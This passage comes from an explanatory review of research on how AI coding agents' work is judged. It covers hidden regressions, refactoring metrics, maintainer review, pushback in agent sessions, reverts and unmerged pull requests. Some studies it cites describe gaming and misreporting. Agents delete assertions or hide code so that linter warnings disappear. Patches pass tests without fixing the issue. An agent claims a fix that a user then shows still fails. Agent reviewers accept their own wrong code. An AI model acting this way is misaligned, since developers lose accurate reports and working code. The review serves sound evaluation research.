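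Code can also pass its tests when the work is unfinished, because the tests don't check whether obsolete code was removed. Yuan and colleagues reran 40 of the tasks, telling the models to repair the software's functionality but not mentioning cleanup. Three models then deleted 28–37 percentage points less of the obsolete code, while the share of broken tests they repaired changed much less.

A second agent could not reliably tell whether the first one's code was correct. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished implementations to review, half of them wrong, without saying who had written them. The reviewers could run the code and write tests, but they were right only 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

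The GPT models also accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37–52% of those by other models. One would expect this if a reviewer that shares the author's assumptions finds the same errors plausible. The test was hard because every wrong implementation had already got past its author. In ordinary use most changes are correct, so a reviewer that accepts nearly everything would be right much more often than in this test, but it would still let most faults through.

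### What an outside check adds

Cuadron and Gupta then told the agent after each failed request that verification had failed, without giving details, and let it try once to repair the code. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across the ten models, and for three of them it could be due to chance. Because the agents did not know what was wrong, their repairs also broke more things, and the share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Restarting on the same code without the message did not help.

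More specific feedback helped more. In tests with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, telling the model once which tests had failed helped about as much as rejecting its work three times without saying why. Occasional errors by the checker did little harm. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected one in ten correct submissions at random, completion fell by at most 2 points.

People who use the software can often give a warning like this. A customer who receives an invoice with old figures knows something is wrong without knowing that a cache exists. However, the agents in the experiment heard about each failure before starting the next request, while a customer may complain weeks later, after the agent has built other features on the faulty code.

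It may also help to tell the agent which tests to run before it submits. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, built a tool that reads a repository and maps which functions call each other, which files import each other and which tests exercise which code. From a list of changed files, this *impact analysis* finds the tests that the change might affect and gives each one a score:

score = 0.7 × w + 0.3 × c

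Here w depends on the type of link between the test and the changed code, and c is the tool's confidence in that link. A test that exercises the changed code directly has w = 0.95 and c = 1, for a score of 0.97. A test that reaches it through other functions has w = 0.70 and c = 0.56, for a score of 0.66. In the caching example, a test of the billing module would score 0.66, which puts it in the middle of three priority levels. The agent looks up the related tests in a text file, runs them and fixes what fails.

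The tool can only point to tests that already exist, and no test in the example would have caught the stale invoices. It would not have helped in the parse_crontab case either, because the code that later broke did not exist yet.

Alonso and colleagues tried the tool with a small version of the model Qwen3-Coder on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests. Without the tool, the agent's patches broke 562 tests that had passed before, or 6.1% of those checked. With the tool, they broke 155, or 1.8%. Telling the agent to write tests first, without saying which existing tests were at risk, increased the share of broken tests to 9.9%. Alonso and colleagues suspect that the long instructions crowded out information the small model needed, and that the agent attempted more ambitious changes.

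However, two tasks account for 390 of the 407 fewer test failures. In one, the agent broke all 322 tests without the tool and 12 with it. In the other, it broke all 80 tests without the tool and submitted nothing with it. The share of patches that broke at least one test stayed at about a third. The tool may have prevented a few large breakages, but these results don't show that it made regressions less common.

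There is somewhat better evidence that seeing the right tests helps. In a side experiment, Cuadron and Gupta put the hidden tests for earlier requests into the repository, where the agent could run them. Success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Some of the gain may have come from names and conventions in the tests that the next request also used.

### Is an agent's working code a worse base than a person's?

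Regressions are a visible problem with an agent's earlier work. Agents might also cause a hidden problem by writing code that passes every test but is harder to build on. Cuadron and Gupta had eleven models attempt the same request on two versions of a project, one written by the developers and one by the model itself. To write its version, the model had retried each earlier request until its code passed. Overall, the success rate was about 1 point lower on the model's own code. Eight of the models showed no clear difference, but Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 did about 3 to 4 points worse on their own code.

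Pan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 100 sequences of three tasks, with five agent systems and two models. Agents solved later tasks 5.6 points less often on their own code than on the developers'. But in two-thirds of these cases, the agent's code was already failing earlier tests. When it passed them all and the next task was not already done, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code. Success here meant solving the task and keeping the earlier tests passing. The difference could be due to chance, but the 95% interval extends to a disadvantage of at most half a point.

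The two studies agree that faults cause most of the harm, but differ on whether some models also write code that is slightly harder to extend. Differences in design could explain this. The studies tested different models, and Pan and colleagues pooled their results across models, so a small deficit in one could disappear in the average. Agents in Pan and colleagues' study also built on at most two earlier changes, compared with up to fourteen in Cuadron and Gupta's, although Cuadron and Gupta did not find that the gap grew steadily with more changes. Chance may also play a part, since one or two weak results among eleven models are not surprising, and the evidence for Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 is borderline.

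Both designs could also miss a real deficit because they include only code the agent got right. Agents may leave worse code in the projects they find hardest, and in the study by Cuadron and Gupta, 9 to 22 of the 140 projects, depending on the model, were not in the comparison. In both studies, the next worker was another agent whose success depended on tests, and people might find the same code much harder to read.

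### Do successful fixes also break things?

Maintainers reject some patches that pass an issue's tests because those patches break other code. But in the study by Alonso and colleagues, no patch that resolved an issue broke a test that had passed before. They concluded that, for their model, correct fixes and regressions were largely separate outcomes. The results from BOBA-Bench seem to contradict this, since in 38.5% of first failures the new request succeeded but something older broke. In RepoClean, 115 runs broke a test file that had passed, and 72 of those also repaired one that had failed.

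The figures conflict much less when they have the same denominator. The 38.5% is a share of failures. In the first attempts on BOBA-Bench, the agents passed the new request's tests about 51,900 times and broke something older in 1,153 of those cases, or roughly 2%. Alonso and colleagues had 91 successful patches across their three set-ups. At the same rate, about two would have caused a regression, so finding none is not very surprising. The 91 patches also came from the same 100 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 91 separate fixes would be.

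The agents also had access to different tests. SWE-bench projects keep their existing tests in the repository, so an agent can run many of the tests that would reveal a regression. In BOBA-Bench, most of the broken tests belonged to earlier requests, and the agent never saw them.

The scoring may also matter. Alonso and colleagues count an issue as resolved if its own tests pass, but the standard SWE-bench grader also requires the older tests to pass. If their counts came from the grader, no patch could have been counted as both resolving an issue and breaking older tests.

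RepoClean defines a fix much more loosely, giving an agent credit for repairing a single test file. None of the 72 runs completed its task. The tasks involved deleting code from about 16 files on average, so an agent had many chances to repair one thing and break another. The runs are evidence that partial repairs often come with regressions, but they provide little evidence about complete repairs.

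A 2% regression rate is easy to miss in a study of single fixes. Over twenty successful requests, it gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one regression, which is in line with BOBA-Bench, where 23–43% of attempts had one.

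## Before-and-after measurement: refactorings that improve the scores

Hidden tests can detect that a change broke something, but not that working code has become harder to read, which was the other problem in the caching example. Researchers have looked for this kind of damage by scoring code before and after an AI system refactors it. Often some scores improve while others get worse, and it is not obvious which to trust.

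### One hundred refactored classes

In *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026) gave a language model 100 Python classes to refactor. A class groups data with the functions, called methods, that work on it. The classes came from ClassEval, a benchmark that supplies a reference solution and tests for each one. They gave the model a list of refactorings from Martin Fowler's standard catalogue, such as moving a piece of code into its own method, and asked it to apply whichever ones fitted. They had the model refactor each class ten times because its output varies. They call the model GPT-4o, but the runs used gpt-4o-mini, a smaller version from July 2024 that is now far out of date.

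The refactored code had fewer style warnings, mainly from Flake8, a tool that checks Python code against formatting and coding conventions. In one class the warnings fell from 22 to 10. Measures of deeper problems, such as likely bugs and poor design, barely changed. On average, 84% of the refactored classes passed all their tests.

The readability scores came from a tool by Simone Scalabrino and colleagues. It uses features such as line length, indentation, names and comments to estimate the probability that people would judge a piece of code readable. The average score fell from 0.620 to 0.596, and the score fell for 71% of the 99 classes in this comparison.

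Midolo and colleagues describe this drop as not statistically significant, although their 95% confidence interval for the change, −0.038 to −0.010, excludes zero. They reached this conclusion because they used a one-sided test, which tests only whether the refactored code was *more* readable. Its p-value of 1.000 is what one would expect if the scores had clearly gone down. Their published test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.0001 for a two-sided test, which tests for a change in either direction, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is still small, at about a quarter of the standard deviation among the original classes.

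The experiment shows that one round of refactoring can move the two scores in opposite directions. It doesn't show that pursuing fewer warnings made the code less readable, because the model had no access to any of these scores while it worked. The choice of refactorings may partly explain the result. Across all the runs, the model extracted a new method 950 times, but introduced a variable to explain a complicated expression only 11 times and renamed a variable only 5 times.

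### The hotel and the calculator

One class manages hotel bookings. Its check-in method compares the number of rooms a guest asks for with the number they have booked, and handles three cases. The model moved the details into four short methods with descriptive names, which made the main method much easier to follow, but the new version checks only whether the two numbers are equal.

| Rooms the guest asks for | Original code | Refactored code |
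|---|---|---|
| As many as booked | Removes the booking | Removes the booking |
| Fewer than booked | Subtracts them from the booking | Subtracts them from the booking |
| More than booked | Refuses and leaves the booking alone | Subtracts them from the booking |

If a guest with two booked rooms tries to check in to three, the refactored code records a booking of −1 rooms. ClassEval's tests caught this because they are unusually thorough, exercising about 98% of the code's branches. In a project that tested only ordinary check-ins, the change would have passed, and its tidy structure might have reassured a reviewer. The model failed to preserve this case even though, unlike the agent that caused the stale invoices, it had all the code it needed.

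The second class does arithmetic with complex numbers. In the original, the addition method adds the numbers' real parts, adds their imaginary parts and combines the results. The methods for subtraction, multiplication and division follow the same pattern, so the class is somewhat repetitive. The model removed the repetition by writing one shared method that can perform any operation. Each of the four methods now passes it a small unnamed function (a *lambda*) containing its formula.

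This version gives the same answers, but to understand addition, a reader now has to work out what the lambda's four inputs are, find the shared method and see what it does with the result. The shared method also stores both parts of the answer in a variable called `real`. The readability score fell from 0.56 to 0.24. Even without the score, most people who compared the two versions would probably find the original easier to follow. Midolo and colleagues say the model often made simple code too abstract in this way.

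### A newer model with the same habit

In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-5.1, on 230 Java files from a public collection of textbook algorithms. The files were already fairly readable because the collection is meant for teaching. The basic prompt was "Refactor this code for improved readability", and they fed each result back to the model until it had rewritten the file five times.

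The model changed a lot of code that needed little work. The first round left only 45% of lines unchanged, though this rose to 92% by the fifth. The average number of methods per file rose from about three to six, and the files grew by about 15 lines of code. Comments within the code almost disappeared. Removing misleading or redundant comments can help, but others record why the code handles an odd case in a certain way, which is the kind of knowledge Naur thought programs fail to convey.

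About 98% of the test results were passes, after the researchers reviewed the failures by hand and excused superficial ones, such as a reworded error message. The pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round. Most of the real failures were in edge cases such as empty input, much like the missing case in the hotel class. The 98% is not directly comparable with the 84% for gpt-4o-mini, because Peitek and colleagues counted individual tests, while Midolo and colleagues counted a class as passing only if it passed every test.

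To see whether the starting point mattered, Peitek and colleagues also tested the model on versions of the files with meaningless names or without comments. After five rounds, all the versions had a similar structure, which suggests that the model applies a fairly consistent standard of readability. Its naming was less consistent. When the prompt emphasised naming, the model kept renaming things on about a fifth of the lines each round, sometimes returning to names it had dropped earlier. A developer who kept asking for better names would therefore keep getting changes, with no sign of when to stop.

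Peitek and colleagues did not measure whether people found the results easier to read. The newer model, like the older one, splits code into more methods, but the experiment doesn't show whether this is still a fault, and two short methods with good names may be clearer than one long one.

### When readability is the aim

Coding agents sometimes set out to make code in real projects more readable. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (Horikawa et al., 2026) searched about 1.4 million commits (saved sets of changes) by five coding agents for words such as "readability" and "clarity". It found 4,115 matching commits and could score the Python code before and after 403 of them.

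The maintainability index, where higher is better, fell in 56.1% of the 403 commits. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7% and fell in only 9.7%. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that the commits often made the code worse by traditional metrics. But this could mean either that the agents failed or that the index is a poor measure of readability.

The index combines the number of lines, cyclomatic complexity and the Halstead measures, which depend on how many operators and operands the code contains. Longer code therefore tends to score lower, and 71.5% of the commits added lines. If a developer split one dense expression into three clearly named steps, many readers would prefer the result, but the index would probably fall. In the calculator class, the original addition method is longer than its replacement because it is broken into named steps in this way.

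The median fall in the index was also tiny, at 0.12 points on a scale of 0 to 100, which no reader would notice. The mean fall was 3.25, so a minority of commits must have had much larger drops. These may have been bad refactorings, but Horikawa and colleagues warn that some commits mix readability work with unrelated changes. New features would lower the index and could also account for some of the rise in cyclomatic complexity.

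To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to judge whether the new code was easier to understand. Two of the researchers read the changes in 231 commits, but only to classify the problems that the agents had addressed. The most common problem was complicated logic, found in 42.4% of commits, compared with 18.2% in an earlier study of human developers. In one commit, for instance, the agent replaced complicated text formatting with a single call to a standard function, which looks like a real improvement.

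Horikawa and colleagues suggest that other agents could monitor such metrics and reject refactorings that increase size or complexity. If the index is a poor measure, this would make matters worse, because the monitoring agent would reject the three named steps and the coding agent would learn to prefer the dense expression.

Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, studied 438 pull requests from the same collection of agents' work. They used a machine-learned tool to classify whether a commit improved each of five qualities. Averaged across the five, the tool found an improvement in 22.5% of commits, ranging from 36.5% for usability to 9.5% for modularity (how cleanly the code divides into separate parts). The tool gives the same label to a quality that stayed the same and one that declined, so the other commits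 were not necessarily harmful. Many of them were small changes, such as renaming a variable.

Almukhtar and colleagues also counted warnings from Pylint, another tool for checking Python code. The count rose in 24% of the files, fell in 20% and did not change in the rest. The most common new warnings were about long lines and missing function descriptions, which matter more in some projects than in others.

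They then looked at how agents had removed warnings in 100 of the cases with the largest reductions. Some changes fixed the underlying problem, for example by replacing an unsafe way of storing data. The most frequent operation, which occurred 42 times, was deleting code. This may have been useful tidying or may have removed something the program needed. In 16 cases the agent deleted an *assertion*, a line that stops the program if some condition is false, and it replaced the assertion with a more reliable check in only 4. Moving code to another file also made warnings disappear from the original file without fixing anything. In one case, Pylint flagged a function for having too many parameters, so the agent replaced them with a single catch-all parameter. That satisfies the rule, but readers can no longer see from the function's first line what it accepts.

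The researchers chose these 100 cases for their large reductions, so the cases are not typical. They still show that a warning count can fall because a problem was repaired, deleted or hidden, and that someone has to read the change to know which.

Maintainers merged 73.5% of the pull requests. Of the merged requests that Pylint could analyse, 54% added at least one new warning, and more than half of those also removed old ones. The maintainers may have missed the new warnings or reasonably decided that a long line didn't matter.

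### Reasons that lie outside the snippet

All these scores depend on the text of a particular file or change, but developers often have wider reasons for refactoring. In *What Were You Thinking?*, Robredo, Esposito and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to infer why developers had refactored code in open-source Java projects. The researchers gave the models the type of refactoring, the commit message and the changed lines, then compared the inferred reasons with ones that developers had given in an earlier survey for the same types of refactoring.

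The models did well when the reason for a refactoring was visible in the code. When a developer had moved identical methods into a shared parent class, for instance, the inferred and reported reasons matched in 8 of 9 comparisons. They matched in only 6 of 34 when a developer had moved a method to a different class, a change that usually makes sense only as part of a plan for the whole program.

Human raters checked a sample of the models' judgements about which reasons matched. When the raters disagreed with the models, they often cited consistency across the project, long-term maintenance or the overall design, none of which the models had access to. The models' reasons tended to be immediate benefits within a single method, such as easier testing.

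The comparison put the models at a disadvantage, because they were fairly small and had no access to the rest of the project. A current coding agent can open other files and look for conventions. But the result shows a limit of any score based on a single file, which is that it can't account for how the rest of the project affects readability. If every other class in a project used lambdas and a shared method for arithmetic, the new calculator might be the better choice, because the team would recognise the pattern immediately.

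Robredo and colleagues also tested whether about 40 software metrics could predict the reasons for a refactoring. The correlations were weak, and most disappeared once they corrected for the large number of tests. A low readability score, for example, did little to predict whether a developer was refactoring for clarity or for another reason.

### Can a score capture readability?

If a score could measure readability accurately, developers could add it to the stated metric, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) summarise a study by Scalabrino and colleagues that tested 121 metrics against how well professional developers understood pieces of code. The metrics included code length, cyclomatic complexity, the readability of comments and the developers'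 own experience. None correlated significantly with understanding, even when the researchers repeated the study with more data. Combining metrics helped somewhat, and when Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the data with different methods, they found a small but significant correlation.

This weakens the main result from the 100 Python classes, because the readability score came from a tool by the same lead researcher. Midolo and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The tool predicts whether people will *call* code readable, not whether they will understand it. A method can have short lines and sensible names and still implement a difficult idea.

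*Cognitive complexity* has better support. The company SonarSource introduced it in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand. It adds a point for each break in straight-line flow, such as a loop or an "if", and extra points when one of these is nested inside another. A loop that contains an "if" adds 3 points, one for the loop and two for the nested "if". A list of three alternatives adds only 1, because a reader can take them in one at a time. Cyclomatic complexity instead scores the list higher, adding 3 for it and 2 for the nested code.

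Muñoz Barón and colleagues collected data from ten earlier experiments, with about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 pieces of code. People generally took longer to understand code with higher cognitive complexity, and rated it as harder. The results were mixed for whether people answered questions about the code correctly and for physical measures such as brain activity. The researchers call cognitive complexity the first validated metric that is based only on code and reflects at least some aspects of understandability.

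A metric may be higher for hard code than for easy code and still be a poor guide to whether a refactoring helped. For example, the loop with an "if" inside it scores 3. If an agent moves the "if" into a separate method, the "if" is no longer nested, so it and the loop each score 1 and the total falls to 2. The program makes the same decisions as before, but the reader has one more place to look. Language models extract methods very often, so they will tend to improve this score whether or not the code becomes clearer.

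The metric also misses the problem in the calculator class. Neither version contains a loop or an "if", so both have a cognitive complexity of zero. The new version is harder to follow because of its extra abstraction and misleading variable name, which the metric does not count.

Developers' acceptance of a metric is weak evidence that it works. SonarSource reported that developers on 22 open-source projects accepted cognitive complexity 77% of the time, meaning that they fixed the code it flagged. But people may defer to a score they are shown. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (Marvin Wyrich and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment in which the comprehensibility score shown beside a piece of code strongly influenced how comprehensible developers said it was, but had no detectable effect on how quickly or correctly they answered questions about it. A team that sees a better score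 after each refactoring might therefore sincerely report that its code is becoming clearer when it is not.

### Language models as judges of readability

A language model can use information that these formulas ignore. It could detect that `real` holds both parts of a complex number, or that a deleted comment explained an unusual rule. A developer could also give it the team's style guide and several neighbouring files, so that it could check whether the code is consistent with the rest of the project. Some evidence suggests that models can explain such judgements usefully. In 44 of 198 comparisons by Robredo and colleagues, a model's explanation for a refactoring agreed with the known reason and added relevant detail, such as why a new name would help.

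Peitek and colleagues describe a system called CodeQUEST, which uses GPT-4o to assess code for readability and four other qualities, then rewrites the code based on the assessment. It improved 41 of 42 examples and found security and scaling problems that conventional tools had missed.

However, the conventional tools used to check CodeQUEST's results were Pylint, Radon and Bandit (a security checker). Horikawa and colleagues used Radon to calculate the maintainability index, so agreement with it is little evidence that people would find the code easier to read. The same model also assessed the code and rewrote it, and may have favored its own style in scoring. GPT-5.1 was consistent in the experiment with Java files, but a model can consistently apply a standard that differs from its users'. Cuadron and Gupta found that coding agents that review programs for correctness often accept their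 own mistakes, and a judge of readability could have the same weakness.

Researchers could test this directly by giving programmers either the original or the refactored version of some code, without showing any scores, and measuring how quickly and accurately they could explain or change it. The researchers could then check whether a model's preferences predicted the results. None of the refactoring studies above did this.

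Even a judge that passed such a test would need information about who will read the code. Readability depends partly on the reader's programming experience and familiarity with the conventions in use. Someone who writes lambdas every day might prefer the shorter calculator, while a student might need the original, so one score cannot be right for both.

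## Expert review and records of use: what people do with code that passes

Readability formulas are a weak guide to whether anyone wants a piece of code, but a project's maintainers make that decision all the time. Some researchers have asked maintainers to review code that had already passed its tests. Others have studied records of ordinary work to see which code developers kept, corrected or threw away.

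### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and addressed 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The main results concern the 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's automated grader.

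The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood when the issue was open, without knowing which patches came from an AI. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. The project's usual automatic checks could not run on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. Nobody had told the agents to write tests, so METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which made the review more lenient than a normal one.

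The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches from the same benchmark that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections probably concerned finishing touches on which maintainers differ. METR therefore divides every score by 68%. For example, if the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

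After this adjustment, the maintainers' merge rate was 24 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate, averaged across the models. Without it, the gap was 35 points. These figures imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and about 23% also satisfied the maintainers, or 33% after the adjustment.

The maintainers chose from three reasons for rejecting a patch: it failed to resolve the issue or contained bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Each reason applied to some patches that had passed the tests. More thorough hidden tests, like those in BOBA-Bench, might have caught some of the bugs and breakages.

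The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches satisfied them much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but more of its patches also passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. Many more of Claude Opus 4's patches passed the tests, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly rose, because they rejected most of the additional passing patches for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

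### Noise in the maintainers' verdicts

Dividing by 68% is a fair correction if strict reviewers reject the same proportion of good patches from agents as from people. The proportions may differ, because the maintainers could have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, or guessed from the style that other patches came from an AI.

The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from this small sample. A standard calculation gives a range of about 54% to 80% for the true acceptance rate of such patches. The adjusted gap would then be between roughly 15 and 29 points, which is substantial even at the lower end.

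The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap may reflect either the project's higher standards or a stricter reviewer.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, but this difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference is 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the grader's.

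METR also converts the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about 50 minutes based on the grader's scores and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The exact values depend on extrapolation because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers the large difference reliable.

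The agents had one attempt at each task and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review, so METR does not claim that the models could not produce mergeable code. Better instructions or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the quality problems, and models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do better without either.

### A stricter review and a more lenient one

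An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, used 18 tasks from stdlib-js and hypothesis, two mature open-source projects with high standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). Reviewers at METR read 15 of the model's pull requests and judged that none could be merged without changes.

Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two were verbose, brittle or otherwise hard to maintain. One did not implement the core of the task correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four mergeable, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do such tasks from scratch. They call these estimates very rough, and they were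 not maintainers of either project.

A result of none out of four is limited evidence against such patches because the sample is so small. Even if maintainers would merge half of them, all four would be rejected about 6% of the time. The standards also differed, since these reviewers counted missing tests as a fault and the maintainers in the later study ignored them. Quality problems were about as common in the pull requests that passed the tests as in those that failed, which suggests that passing the tests is a poor indicator of quality, though the numbers are tiny.

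Tests can also undervalue code. In 2023, when programmers mostly used language models to complete short pieces of code, Victor Dibia and colleagues asked 49 experienced developers how valuable they found a model's suggestions. Their study, *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, found that developers usually valued code that passed its tests, but also valued failing code if it saved them effort overall. For instance, a function with one wrong condition can be quicker to correct than to write from scratch. A score that combined test results with similarity to a reference solution had a 14% stronger correlation with the developers' ratings.

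The maintainers in METR's later study applied a stricter standard because they had to decide whether code was finished. They also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the automated grader, and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid solution. Code that fails the grader may therefore be useful as a draft, even though very little of it is ready to merge.

### Corrections during real work

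A reviewer who sees each patch once can't tell how the work might have gone with some guidance. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from the conversations of developers who had installed a tool that logs their sessions with coding agents and links each session to the resulting commits. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects.

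The analysis of pushback covers Claude Code, the agent in about 69% of the sessions. Pushback means a correction, a rejection or a report that something does not work. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in 45.7%, so they objected in about half of all turns. In one session, a user pointed out that the agent had overlooked a data field it could have used. In another, the agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that it still did not work. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

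This does not mean that half of the agent's work failed. Changing the requirements partway through a task also counts as a correction. A long session may include several small corrections and still end well, and a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Some of the patches that maintainers rejected in METR's study might likewise have been acceptable after one comment.

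The figure of one half is also approximate, because a small language model labelled the messages. On 100 messages that people had labelled, it correctly identified whether the user was pushing back 79% of the time, and the type of message 67% of the time. Two human annotators agreed on whether there was pushback in 94% of messages.

Baumann and colleagues also used a model to assign each session to a type of user:

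- *Expert nitpickers* keep the same goal throughout and make precise corrections to how the agent carries it out.
- *Vague requesters* give broad instructions and leave most decisions to the agent.
- *Mind changers* alter the goal itself during the session.
- *Other* covers sessions that are too short to judge or fit none of these.

Nitpickers were the most common type. They made up 36.7% even of "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code. Mind changers accounted for only 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions and 8.0% of the rest. Most objections therefore seem to have been about how the agent did the work rather than a change in what the user wanted.

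The categories are too coarse to show whether users knew all their requirements at the start. Suppose the developer in the caching example saw the new report and only then realised that its figures had to be current. The session would probably count as nitpicking, because the overall goal, a faster report, hadn't changed. But it would also involve criteria drift, a change in the developer's standards caused by seeing the output. The model's labels also matched the human ones only 69% of the time, and that error rate could greatly distort the count of a rare type.

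The developers volunteered to have their sessions logged and adopted a new tool early, so they may be unusual. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project, and Entire.io is the company behind the logging tool. Work on private company code could look quite different.

### How much code survives

Baumann and colleagues compared the lines that agents wrote with the lines that ended up in commits, and found that 59.4% survived. The lost lines include those that the agent replaced before the user had a chance to object. When these are excluded, the survival rate is 65.4%. Most of the loss came from code that the user decided not to commit.

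In the first version of the dataset, from April 2026, the figure was 44.3%. Agents may have improved in the five months between the versions, but the sample also changed. The number of projects rose from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

The dataset omits sessions in which the user gave up and committed nothing, so it misses the worst failures and makes agents look better than they are. It also counts code that a user rewrites in another form as lost, which makes agents look worse. This second error seems small, since the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them the code did not come back in any form. The calculation covers only the sessions whose lines they could trace to a particular commit, which is a little under half.

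In vibe-coding sessions, 65.0% of the agent's lines survived, compared with 55.9% when the person wrote part of the code. Baumann and colleagues point out that either better output or less scrutiny could explain the difference. The stale cache in the running example would have counted as surviving code, at least until a customer complained.

### What happens after the merge

A longer follow-up can catch some of these late discoveries. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) looked for reverts (commits that undo an earlier change) in the 90 days after projects merged a pull request. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025.

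| Author of the pull request | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

The human rate lies between the rates for Codex and Devin, and the other three agents' rates do not differ clearly from it. A general claim that maintainers regret merging agents' code does not fit these figures. Averaging all the agents would also hide these differences.

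Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file each pull request changed most. This method misses code that someone quietly rewrote, and it may count reverts of other people's changes to the same file. Developers also choose which agent gets which task, so Codex may have had easier tasks. The human pull requests come from 810 projects that agents also contributed to, but at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex pull requests in the comparison come from other projects.

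The result for later maintenance depends even more on the measure. Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But its median pull request changed 495 lines, while the median human one changed 52, so dividing by size makes Claude Code look far better. The difference in the raw number of follow-up commits was negligible.

Studies of security disagree in a similar way. Baumann and colleagues used Semgrep, a static-analysis tool, and found 0.47 new security warnings per 1,000 committed lines in vibe-coding sessions, against 0.12 when people wrote all the code. Kraishan searched added lines for eight kinds of risky pattern, at least one of which appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones.

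Both results could be right, because vibe coding by early adopters differs from submitting pull requests to established projects. The tools also check for different things, and a third of Semgrep's warnings came from a single rule about how projects specify the versions of their automated build steps. Neither study confirmed that an attacker could exploit the code.

### Why pull requests stay unmerged

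Researchers often treat a merged pull request as a sign of good code and a closed one as a sign of bad code. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined 8,106 pull requests in which agents tried to fix something. Projects had merged 65.0% of them, closed 26.1% without merging and left the rest open. Two of the researchers then read 326 of the closed pull requests and determined the main reason each had not been merged.

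| Kind of reason | Share | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 39% | Failed tests (18.1%), wrong or incomplete fix (15.3%), failed deployment (3.1%), failed build (2.1%) |
| Priorities | 30% | Another pull request resolved the issue (22.1%), issue obsolete or unimportant (8.0%) |
| Process | 28% | Inactivity (9.2%), unfinished review (5.5%), rejection after review and revision (4.9%), no review (4.6%), no explanation (4.0%) |
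| Other | 3% | Archived project, login problems and similar causes |

Well over half of these closures had no recorded technical cause. In more than a fifth of cases, someone else had fixed the problem first. Many of the technical failures were plain errors that failed the project's tests. Maintainers rejected only 4.9% after the agent had revised its work in response to comments, though some of the wrong or incomplete fixes may also have passed their tests.

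A low merge rate can result from duplicated work or slow reviewing as well as poor code. Codex had 81.6% of its fixes merged and Devin had 42.9%, but we can't tell from those figures alone how much better Codex's code was.

### Merged fixes that were no faster

A merge is also weak evidence that a change achieved its purpose. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 pull requests in which six agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. Caching, the technique in the running example, was the most common method and the main one in 20% of the fixes.

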